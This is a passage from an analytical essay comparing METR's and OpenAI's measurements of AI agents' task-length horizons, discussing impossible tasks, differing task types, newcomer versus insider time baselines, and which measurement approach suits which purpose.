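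The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. METR checks that its tasks can be done, but a researcher may ask an agent for something that no one could do, or that needs access the agent lacks. If a fifth of requests at every length were like that, a perfect agent would succeed on 80% of tasks, and an agent that also failed some of the possible ones would fall below 80% even on short tasks. If 15% were impossible, removing them would roughly double OpenAI's implied 80% horizon in October, from 16 minutes to 33, and raise its 50% horizon proportionally less, from 2 h 13 min to about three and a half hours.

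### Tasks or durations?

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes METR for using contrived software tasks and for timing a small, biased sample of people. Both could contribute to Naam's gap, but in different ways.

Results can differ greatly between kinds of task. In OpenAI's own data, success ranges from 25% on one kind of work to 79% on another. If the tasks in both groups were equally long, the slope implied by the October figures would turn that gap into a 39-fold difference in horizon. METR has found that horizons differ by orders of magnitude between domains, and it put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Results also depend on how the work is scored. In an August research update, METR (2025) gave agents 18 real issues from two open-source projects and scored their solutions both with the original tests and by hand. The issues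 had taken maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. Agents did much worse when a person judged whether the work was usable.

The durations may also differ, even if both sets are accurate, because METR and OpenAI may have different people in mind. METR's hours are for a newcomer. If OpenAI's are for a researcher who already knows the code, the same work has a shorter duration in OpenAI's records. On METR's repository issues, newcomers needed about 60 to 90 minutes more than maintainers. Adding that to a 12-minute task makes it six to eight times as long, but it would hardly change a 40-hour task. The effect is again greatest at the very short lengths where Naam makes the comparison.

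If 15% of OpenAI's requests were impossible and its hours were for insiders, the internal 80% horizon would be about an hour and a half to two hours for a newcomer, compared with the converted six and a half hours. That would shrink the 33-fold gap to a factor of three or four, which could easily come from messier tasks and stricter standards of success. Both assumptions are guesses, but OpenAI could test them by having people outside the company attempt a sample of its tasks.

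### Which substitute suits which purpose

To measure a horizon in hours, METR has no real alternative to timing people on a random sample of tasks. Getting one success on each of thirty 40-hour tasks would cost about the same as the three successes on each of ten tasks budgeted earlier, and METR would learn far more about the estimates for the rest of the suite.

An index is better for someone who only wants to know whether progress has sped up or which of two models is stronger, because human durations would only add another source of error to these comparisons.

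A company deciding what to delegate should use its own records, since success on its own tasks matters more than success on METR's. To measure improvement in the models, it would have to rerun a fixed sample of old tasks. Fixed budgets suit open-ended optimisation, where a manager wants the best result within a set number of days. Team time is worth trying for projects of several hundred hours, which a company would not give to one person.
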